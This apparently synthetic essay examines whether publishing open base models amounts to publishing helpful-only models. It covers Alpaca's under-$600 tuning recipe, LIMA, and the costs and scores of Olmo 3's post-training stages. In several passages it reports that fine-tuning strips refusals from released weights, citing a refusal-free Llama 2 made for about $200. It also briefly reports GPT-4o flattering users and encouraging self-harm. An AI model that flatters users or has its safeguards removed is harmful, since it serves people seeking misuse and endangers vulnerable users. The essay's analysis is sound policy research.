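# Cheap instruction tuning of open base models and what safety training at release can and cannot prevent

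## The claim that an open base model is a helpful-only model

Developers build a large language model, a program that generates text, in stages. Pretraining, the longest and usually the most expensive stage, produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Cheaper stages then turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and, in most commercial products, refuses some of them. Many developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. Some publish the base model alongside the finished assistant, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. One argument about the risk of this practice is that publishing a base model amounts to publishing a model that will help with anything, because anyone who downloads it can carry out the cheaper stages themselves and skip the part that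 teaches refusal.

People often call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the narrower term *open-weight* for most of them, because their developers do not release the training code or training data.

### One prompt and three kinds of model

During pretraining, the developer runs trillions of *tokens* (words and pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next one. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of technical knowledge because they all help prediction. Nothing in the procedure rewards doing what a user asks. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, as saying that predicting words is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform."

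OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares the base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a tuned version of it, on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 replied with more prompts, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is quite sensible as a prediction, since a line like the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

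*Instruction tuning* accounts for most of that difference. It is a form of *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller dataset, in this case instructions paired with good answers. OpenAI hired people to write such answers and to rank several outputs for each prompt. It used the rankings to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. All the training after pretraining is called *post-training*, and it had a large effect on usefulness. The hired raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

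*Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It is separate from instruction tuning, and OpenAI treated it that way in 2022. The company warned that learning to follow instructions might make its models easier to misuse. It wrote that the remedy was to have them refuse certain instructions, and called doing this reliably an open research problem. A *chat model* is a model that has gone through instruction tuning and, usually, safety training.

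A *helpful-only model* has learned to follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It would answer the moon prompt as a chat model would. For example, it might say (the example is invented) that astronauts flew a rocket to the moon, walked about and came home. The two models differ only on harmful requests, which the chat model should decline and the helpful-only model should answer.

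How often a chat model refuses requests depends on its developer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested officially released chat models on a set of clearly harmful requests and found that refusal rates varied widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests. The developers do not disclose their safety data, so the comparison cannot show what caused the differences, but it shows that a model can still refuse very little after a company's full post-training. A developer can also lower refusals on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model trained to refuse fewer risky cybersecurity requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. OpenAI limited access to vetted customers, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

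### The argument in premises

The claim about open base models rests on four premises.

1. Pretraining supplies the capability.
2. Instruction tuning brings that capability out cheaply.
3. Refusals depend on training data that whoever does the tuning may leave out.
4. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor what people do with them.

The early evidence that capability comes from pretraining is OpenAI's own account of InstructGPT, which says that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by clever prompting. OpenAI reasoned that tuning had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies for the view that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.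 Core knowledge is not quite the same as capability, though, since a model may have absorbed a textbook and still be poor at working through a long problem. Developers also put far more into post-training now than OpenAI did in 2022, so how much of a current model's skill comes from pretraining is an empirical question.

The 2% figure also supports the premise that tuning is cheap, but only relative to pretraining. Most individuals still can't afford 2% of a pretraining budget plus a hired workforce. Stanford's Alpaca project made the premise persuasive in 2023 by getting a base model to follow instructions for under $600.

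It seems almost true by definition that refusals depend on the tuner's data, since OpenAI had to teach refusal as an additional behavior. But some recent base models refuse some harmful requests before any tuning, possibly because their pretraining text contains output from other companies' assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says nobody can rule out the presence of such output in the pretraining text of Llama and Mistral.

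The premise about recall and monitoring is the least disputed. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and at times encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A company that serves a model itself can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine can switch such filters off. Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise write in a joint paper that once the weights are out, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (reported in Help Net Security's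 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that *releasing a base model is in effect releasing a helpful-only model*. It depends only on the premises about capability, cheap tuning and optional refusals. However, the two models may differ in quality. When a laboratory makes a helpful-only model, it typically gives that model most of its post-training and leaves out or removes the refusals. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars tuning a base model gives it a small fraction of that training. If long post-training adds real skill, the cheaply tuned model will follow any instruction but carry out difficult ones less well than the laboratory's model.

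A stronger conclusion is that *safety training at release cannot limit determined misuse*. If the developer has published the base weights, this follows because an attacker can ignore the chat model and start from the base. If the developer has published only the chat model, the conclusion also requires that further tuning can remove the refusals the developer put in. Casper and colleagues think it can. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, that thousands of open text models tuned to remove safeguards already circulate, and that a defence can at most make the work onerous.

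Safety training still prevents some misuse, because people who download a chat model and type in a harmful request will often get a refusal, and some of them will give up. The argument does not cover how large that fraction is, though it matters a good deal. Outsiders can also tune some closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and several of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. Unlike with open weights, the company providing the service can inspect the tuning data and withdraw access.

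Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, faced this conclusion in 2023. He had described a future in which companies publish the weights of chat models with fairly heavy filters trained in. A reader suggested that undoing safety training might cost 1 to 5% as much as pretraining, and asked why safety-trained weights would be acceptable to publish if Lambert thought pretrained weights would one day be too dangerous. Lambert granted that this was "a big missing part" of his argument. By the end of the exchange he had decided that safety measures must apply where somebody serves a model to users, and that the weights themselves "do very little".

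He did not go on to say that companies should stop publishing weights, and he was right to see that as a separate step. The strongest conclusion, that *developers should not release sufficiently capable weights*, is a judgement about what to do. The four premises describe only how models work and how files spread, and they would hold equally for a model that could do nothing worse than write bad verse. To reach a rule against release one has to add premises about the world:

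5. The model gives *uplift*, meaning that a person attempting something seriously harmful does better with it than with other resources.
6. The release adds *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what existing tools and sources, including the models already in circulation, have created.
7. That added risk outweighs the benefits of release, and no milder measure would bring it down far enough.

A new open model can provide uplift while adding almost no marginal risk. For example, it might help a novice more than a search engine does, but no more than a model that has been free to download for a year. The word "sufficiently" is also important because it makes the rule conditional. Someone can accept the rule and hold that no open model so far has met the condition.

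Lambert's reader on Interconnects listed the points at which defenders of open weights usually reject the argument. Some do not believe that models will ever become dangerous enough, which amounts to denying uplift. Others do not accept that the same tool helps attackers more than defenders, so they would rather everybody had it. A third group hopes for safety training that survives later attempts to remove it, which would block the argument at a much earlier step.

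Developers of open-weight models have since taken a position that does not fit neatly into any of these. Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, grants in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that open models carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible. It concludes that a developer should test each model, judge how well the surrounding defences could cope, and choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in the paper covered by Help Net Security, likewise hold that openness "alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Both positions are compatible with the first four premises. The remaining disagreement is over uplift, marginal risk and the balance with benefits, and settling it requires measurement.

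### Why laboratories build helpful-only models themselves

Companies that keep their weights private also make helpful-only models, mainly to measure uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of how far the model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. A chat model refuses many of the test questions, and each refusal counts as a failure, so the score comes out too low. Anthropic therefore used an earlier snapshot of the model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, for its expert sessions, its trials with human participants and some of its automated tests.

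The experts rated the uplift they got on a scale from 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, meaning insight on a par with a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the help saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0, which shows how imprecise such ratings can be. The scale is also of limited use in arguments about release, because it measures uplift over books and search engines but not marginal risk over other available models.

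Anthropic had used the same method in July 2026 to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed, and the fully trained version refused. Nobody could have told from the refusal alone whether the model was incapable or unwilling.

Even a developer's own helpful-only model is an imperfect measure of capability. Anthropic noticed that its version still refused, or did poorly on, a small fraction of the biology tasks. Reviewers also found that it guessed at figures and overstated what its plans could achieve, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished one. Removing refusals may therefore reduce quality somewhat, in which case the laboratory's score would slightly underestimate what the weights could do.

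The same document shows how much of a closed model's protection is outside the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic can apply different safeguards to the two because every request passes through its own systems.

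### Where each premise meets a test

The Alpaca project showed what instruction tuning costs (premise 2). Olmo 3's developer published the model at each stage of training, so others can check how much capability comes from pretraining (premise 1). Experiments on how base models answer harmful requests test whether refusals depend on the tuner's data (premise 3). A 2023 hackathon with a refusal-free Llama 2 extended the argument to uplift (premise 5), and critics replied that it had not measured marginal risk (premise 6). Trials with novices test uplift in laboratory work. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might and compared the result with open models already available, which bears on marginal risk. The Deep Ignorance project removed hazardous documents from the pretraining data to find out whether a developer can publish a base model that lacks the dangerous capability.

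## Alpaca: instruction following for under $600

Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023 as base models. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) called their lack of instruction tuning an enormous usability problem. He had wondered how much it would cost to fix.

In March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford described in *Alpaca* how they had turned the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, into an assistant for less than $600.

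### The recipe

The Stanford group got its training examples from text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model that anyone could query for a fee, instead of hiring people to write them, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT.

The method and its 175 handwritten example tasks came from *Self-Instruct* (2022). For each request to text-davinci-003, Stanford's script picked three of the examples at random and placed them at the start of a numbered list of twenty. Rules above the list required varied verbs, answers under 100 words, and no tasks that a text model can't do, such as drawing a picture. text-davinci-003 then continued the list, writing new tasks and answering them. Repeating this process produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500.

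The group then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100s, the type of data-centre GPU Meta had used to pretrain the model, and cost less than $100.

Each example therefore cost just under one cent to generate and about a fifth of a cent to train on. Training took 24 GPU-hours (8 GPUs for 3 hours). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that pretraining the 7B model took 82,432 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so Stanford's tuning used about 0.03% as much. OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT was under 2%. At Stanford's hourly rate, the pretraining run would have cost roughly $340,000. That excludes most of Meta's spending, because developing the whole LLaMA family occupied 2,048 of these chips for about five months.

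The $600 also excludes the researchers' time and what OpenAI had paid to build text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues named two obstacles for a university group, getting a strong pretrained model and getting good instruction data, and in both cases a company had already done the expensive work. This hardly matters for the argument about open base models, since anyone else who downloads a base model benefits from the same work.

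### What the same job costs now

The price has fallen since. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) gives about $2 an hour as the December 2025 market rate for an H100, the faster successor to the A100. At that rate 24 GPU-hours cost $48, even ignoring the gain in speed. The same paper reports generating about 200 million tokens of fine-tuning data with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for about $120. At 300 tokens per example, a generous estimate given the limit on answers, Alpaca's 52,000 examples come to about 16 million tokens and would cost around $10. Repeating the whole project would thus cost about $60, a tenth of the original price, and less for someone who used Stanford's examples, which are free to download.

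That is an estimate. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports an actual run that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model twice the size of Alpaca, on 75,000 coding instructions. Three passes through the data took about two hours on 64 GPUs, or about 128 GPU-hours. That would cost about $256 if the chips rented at the H100 price.

The cost of data now depends mostly on how long and complicated the examples are. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that a laboratory could replace a set of 500,000 mathematics examples for about $100, so each example would cost a fiftieth of what Stanford paid. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts the cost at about 1.5 cents for a long training conversation in which an assistant has to use software tools over several turns.

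For someone with bad intentions, the one weak point of Stanford's recipe was that it needed OpenAI, which could cut off a customer and whose terms already prohibited using its models to develop competitors. *REFINE-AF* (2025) shows that no such company is needed. It started from the same 175 tasks but had the base models (Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion parameters) write the training examples themselves. Producing 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single A100, and none of the later phases took more than 120 hours. The 20 days come to 480 GPU-hours, which would cost under $1,000 at $2 an hour. This is slower and more expensive than paying for a commercial model's answers, but an individual could still afford it and do all of it on a private machine.

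### How good was Alpaca?

Stanford judged Alpaca's quality by a blind comparison. Five student authors looked at pairs of answers, one from Alpaca and one from text-davinci-003, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised the group and is the main reason the project became famous.

It is weak evidence for parity, though. The judges had built Alpaca, and blinding helps less when judges know a model's habits. The test instructions came from *Self-Instruct*, which also supplied the seed tasks, and covered things like emails, social media and productivity tools. There are 252 of them, so 73 comparisons are missing from the tally. They may have been ties, but Taori and colleagues don't say. They acknowledged that the evaluation was limited in scale and diversity, and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it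 gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974.

Largely the same group ran a better test two months later. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) recruited 16 crowdworkers through a qualifying exam and used 805 instructions from five sources. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of comparisons, but preferred the untuned LLaMA 7B to text-davinci-003 in only 6.5%. For everyday requests, a few hours of tuning had closed most of the gap between a base model and a commercial assistant.

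The crowdworkers also judged a version trained on only 10,000 of the examples, which won 44.3% of the time. Dubois and colleagues don't think it was better than the full Alpaca, and their automated judges ranked the full Alpaca higher. Still, the other four-fifths of the data seems to have added no improvement that people noticed, and the 10,000 examples would have cost about $100.

### Style and ability

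All these comparisons measure which answer people prefer. Judges who can't easily check the content may choose a confident, tidy answer even when it is wrong.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. At first the results looked like Stanford's, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and adding more data did not help.

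On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7B base model got 17% right and ChatGPT got 31%. After training on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, the 7B model got only 10%, but it had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second attempt. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explained a point about reinforcement learning with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

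The fall from 17% to 10% probably overstates the loss of knowledge. The benchmark counts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to chat can lose points by giving the right name in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the conversational data conflicts with the form of the test. When they trained the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score rose to 22%.

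Professional tuning can lower scores too. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that the same question-answering system scored 0.602 with the base version of Google's gemma-3-27b and 0.517 with the instruction-tuned version. But Touvron and colleagues found that a brief round of instruction tuning raised the largest LLaMA from 63.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Whether a score goes up or down seems to depend a lot on how closely the training examples resemble the test.

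This critique refutes the idea that $600 buys a copy of a commercial model, but it mostly strengthens the argument about open base models. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly draws them out. Larger base models improved their imitators far more than extra data did. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily reproduce the behavior of the other's assistant. On this view, Alpaca was limited by LLaMA 7B, and the same cheap procedure applied to a much more capable base model would produce a much more capable assistant.

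### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, choosing for quality and variety, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful tone.

Crowdworkers compared the result with other assistants on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer it to a 65B model trained on Stanford's 52,000 examples. They judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. In a separate experiment with the 7B model, Zhou and colleagues found that using sixteen times as many examples didn't improve results, but better answers and more varied questions did.

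Tuning LIMA took very little computing. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and fifteen passes through them make 11 million, or 0.0008% of the 1.4 trillion on which Meta pretrained the model. If the tuning ran as efficiently as the pretraining, it took around eight GPU-hours, less than Alpaca needed for a model a ninth the size. Most of the effort went into preparing the examples carefully, which Zhou and colleagues describe as hard to scale up. They also warn that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produces a weak answer.

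From this they drew the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a forum troll, a textbook or a helpful expert, and tuning makes it write like the expert. If this were entirely true, the cheaply tuned model would be about as capable as the laboratory's own helpful-only model.

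LIMA can't establish that by itself, because it too relied mainly on people's preferences. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 LIMA-style examples with training on 1,000 examples of a particular skill. The specialised set did far better on both mathematics and multi-step questions. Evidently, a thousand examples can change more than a model's tone, and a general-purpose set leaves some of the model's ability unused.

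Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that allows measurement. They ask how much information one must add to a model to reach a given score on a task:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the weights θ

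The program may include training examples, extra weights or just a prompt, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

On school mathematics problems, the untuned base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much larger ones brought no substantial gain. SmolLM3, a smaller model, fits the hypothesis less well. Its base version needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%, while the version that had been through its developer's full post-training reached 82.8% with very little added. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit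 of post-training, because the developer's data included the training sets for these benchmarks. But it suggests that extensive post-training can add ability that cheap post-training doesn't. The stages of Olmo 3 allow a more detailed check.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the same measure to dangerous tasks by estimating how much a model's weights shorten the shortest program for the task. If the weights hardly shorten it, publishing them would not make the task easier. This is only a proposal for now, because it requires an estimate of how long the program would be without any model.

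### Refusals and the decision to publish

None of these researchers were trying to build a helpful-only model, and their results show that a model trained on another model's answers can also learn its refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included 13 full or partial refusals, with explanations, among their 1,000 examples. Their model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. They did not train a version without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how much of the model's caution came from them. But anyone assembling such a dataset can find and remove the refusals, as the makers of a refusal-free Llama 2 did later in 2023 for about $200.

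Taori and colleagues wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and gave this as one of three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research, along with Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms. They reported no test of how often Alpaca refused harmful requests. The protections they added were in the public demo, which passed text through OpenAI's content filter and put a statistical watermark in the output so that others might recognise it. They later took the demo down, citing the cost of hosting and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and saying that it had mostly served its purpose.

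Withdrawing the demo did nothing about the recipe, the data or the training code, which were already public. The group had foreseen this, and wrote that people could get around the protections by training their own model, or by using Alpaca's weights once those were out. (It was still asking Meta for guidance about releasing them.)

The Alpaca team accepted that publishing the recipe would show what was feasible and allow more people, "including bad actors", to make harmful models. But they thought it would also help academic research and might prompt others to work on defences, and they judged that these benefits outweighed the risk. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and code would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple.

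The second step is fairly convincing for anyone who already had LLaMA and could run a training job, but less so for people who could download a finished model but would never have trained one. For many of them, $600 and the programming skill required were a real barrier. The reasoning also takes as its baseline a situation the group had just created, so it depends mostly on the first step, which is a judgement about benefits rather than a measurement of harm. Developers who have published base models since then face a different baseline, because the recipe is public whatever they do and their releases add a better model to apply it to.

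## Olmo 3: what each stage of post-training adds

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a cheaply tuned base model should come close to the developer's own assistant. Checking this requires versions of a model from every stage of training, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published these for Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 as other models whose intermediate versions anyone can download.

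### The stages and their cost

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce the base model. The 32B version was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, including web pages, scientific papers and code. A short second stage, *midtraining*, used selected material that included mathematics problems, instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. It took less than 4% of the tokens but raised the average mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7. The last stage trained the model to handle long documents. Because of midtraining, the base model that people download has already had some of an assistant's training.

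Ai2 turned this base into two assistants. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Each went through three stages of post-training.

*Instruction tuning* works as it did for Alpaca, but on a much larger scale. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.25 million examples. Most of the step-by-step reasoning in them came from two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

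*Preference training* shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and makes the better one more likely. Ai2 took Think's better answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The contrast between them was essential, since fine-tuning a development version of the 7B model on only the better answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

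*Reinforcement learning* has the model attempt each problem several times. A program checks the answers to mathematics and coding problems, and another language model grades ordinary conversation. Each attempt then gets a value:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the same problem

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For example, if two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

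Other developers order the stages differently. Reinforcement learning came before preference training in Apertus 1.5, and before instruction tuning in three of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The gain from a stage therefore depends partly on which stages came before it.

Ettinger and colleagues report how long each training stage of the 32B Think model ran and on how many chips. The GPU-hours and costs below are calculated from those figures, using their price of $2 per H100-hour.

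| Stage | Data | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, all three stages | over 5.5 trillion tokens | about 1,040,000 | $2.1 million |
| Instruction tuning | 2.25 million examples | 37,000 (four runs) | $74,000 |
| Preference training | up to 200,000 pairs | at most 1,150 per run | $2,300 per run |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | about 105,000 problems | about 27,000 | $54,000 |
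| Reinforcement learning, extended | the same problems | a further 113,000 | $226,000 |

Olmo 3's post-training took about 17% as much GPU time as training the base model, compared with under 2% for InstructGPT. The 17% excludes the computing used to generate the examples and work out the recipe on smaller models. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing mainly because the model has to write so much. Its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Ai2 used about five times as much computing to generate them as to train the model on them.

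### Scores after each stage

The table gives percentages for the 32B models. MATH is a set of math competition problems, and AIME is a single, harder competition. HumanEval tests writing short programs, and LiveCodeBench tests solving programming-contest problems. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA, and PopQA tests knowledge of single facts, many of them obscure. "Tuned", "Pref." and "RL" mark scores after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The last column includes the extended run.

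| | Base | Instruct: tuned | Instruct: pref. | Instruct: RL | Think: tuned | Think: pref. | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 65.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 76.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
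| PopQA | – | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |

The assistants' columns are comparable with one another, but not directly with the base column. Ai2 tested the base model with a separate set of tests. It tested the assistants on a stricter version of HumanEval and let them generate up to 32,000 tokens.

Instruction tuning accounted for most of the Think model's improvement from post-training. The two later stages added 0.6 points on MATH and about 7 on AIME and LiveCodeBench. In the Instruct model, the later stages raised AIME much more, from 12.7 to 67.8, but much of that gain was probably recovery of an ability the model had recently shown. Ai2 started Instruct from the instruction-tuned version of Think, which already scored 73.5. Training on two million examples of direct answers seems to have suppressed the long working that AIME requires, and the later stages, which again allowed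 answers of thousands of tokens, restored most of it.

The extended run of reinforcement learning cost a further $226,000. It raised Think's score from 76.8 to 80.6 on AIME and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as limits on wording. The training problems included constraints of the same kind. Chat quality fell by five points. Ai2 stopped the run because it had run out of compute, though scores were still rising.

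### Why facts gain less than reasoning

The later stages changed MMLU and PopQA scores little, and Think's PopQA score ended lower than it had been after instruction tuning. One likely reason is how advantage is calculated. If a model solves a hard equation in two of eight attempts, training can reinforce the successful ones. But a model that has never learned a minor politician's birthplace will usually get it wrong all eight times, so every advantage is zero, and Ai2 discards such groups because they provide no training signal. The problems were also mostly mathematics, code and precise instructions, with few factual questions. Ettinger and colleagues did not test this explanation, but results from the previous generation fit it. The finished OLMo 2 32B scored 37.2 on PopQA, better than Olmo 3 Think, and only 49.2 on MATH.

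A model can work out some MMLU answers without having to recall them. That probably explains why Think scores 5.5 points higher than Instruct, although both come from the same base model.

Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning may only make a model reliable at tasks it already manages occasionally. Their preference training seems to have done more, since the model trained on preference pairs solved more AIME problems than its predecessor even when both models had 32 tries at each problem.

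Tools can supply facts that the weights lack. The 7B Instruct model correctly answered 3.3% of the factual questions in SimpleQA from memory and 79.2% with web search. On LitQA2, which asks about the contents of scientific papers, access to a literature database raised its score from 24.4 to 38.2. The same access lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 36.0 to 29.8, so a model has to learn to use such tools. Olmo 3 Instruct's training included about 228,000 examples of tool use. Most of the skill was in place after instruction tuning, at least in the 32B model. The later stages raised that model's LitQA2 score from 47.6 to 55.6, which is about six more correct answers out of 75.

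### How far a cheaply tuned model would fall short

Ai2 did not tune Olmo 3 on a budget like Alpaca's, so the size of the gap between a cheaply tuned version and the finished models has to be inferred. The best evidence is a development version of the 7B model whose only post-training was instruction tuning on direct answers. The table compares it with the finished 7B assistants. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

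| | Instruction tuning only | Finished Instruct | Finished Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 87.3 | 95.1 |
| HumanEval (strict) | 63.8 | 77.2 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 40.4 | 46.2 |

Someone who spends a few hundred dollars training a model on general instructions and short answers would probably get scores no better than those in the first column. Their model would recall facts nearly as well as the developer's chat model, but it would solve perhaps two-thirds as many mathematics problems and fewer than half as many contest programming problems. It would solve about a sixth as many contest programming problems as the Think model. On hard science questions, it would do little better than guessing.

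The gap could be larger for a developer that spends more on reinforcement learning than Ai2 did. It could be smaller on a particular task if someone tunes the model only for that task, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. None of these benchmarks resembles a long practical project, harmful or not.

So cheap tuning on data like Alpaca's brings out a base model's knowledge fairly well but its long reasoning poorly. But Ai2 has published its training examples, and someone with more money can use them. The instruction-tuned version of Think is a merger of two training runs, which would cost about $37,000 to repeat, under 2% of the cost of the base model. That version scores 73.5 on AIME, compared with 80.6 for the finished model. Someone who instead removes the refusals from a published chat model keeps all the developer's post-training and doesn't need to do any of this tuning.

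### Small sets of worked reasoning

Part of the gain may cost much less than $37,000. While choosing the data for Think, Ai2 fine-tuned an internal version of OLMo 2 on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of worked reasoning in mathematics, code and science. It started from a checkpoint from long-document training, apparently a base model. Ai2 developed its recipes on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The tuned model scored 74.6 on MATH. The OLMo 2 chat models, which went through Ai2's full post-training for that generation, scored 30.1 (7B) and 49.2 (32B).

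Ettinger and colleagues give no cost for this experiment. At the rate of the main instruction-tuning runs, training on 100,000 examples of similar length would take about 100 GPU-hours for a 7B model and 400 for a 32B model, or roughly $200 to $800. This estimate excludes generating the examples, which others had already done.

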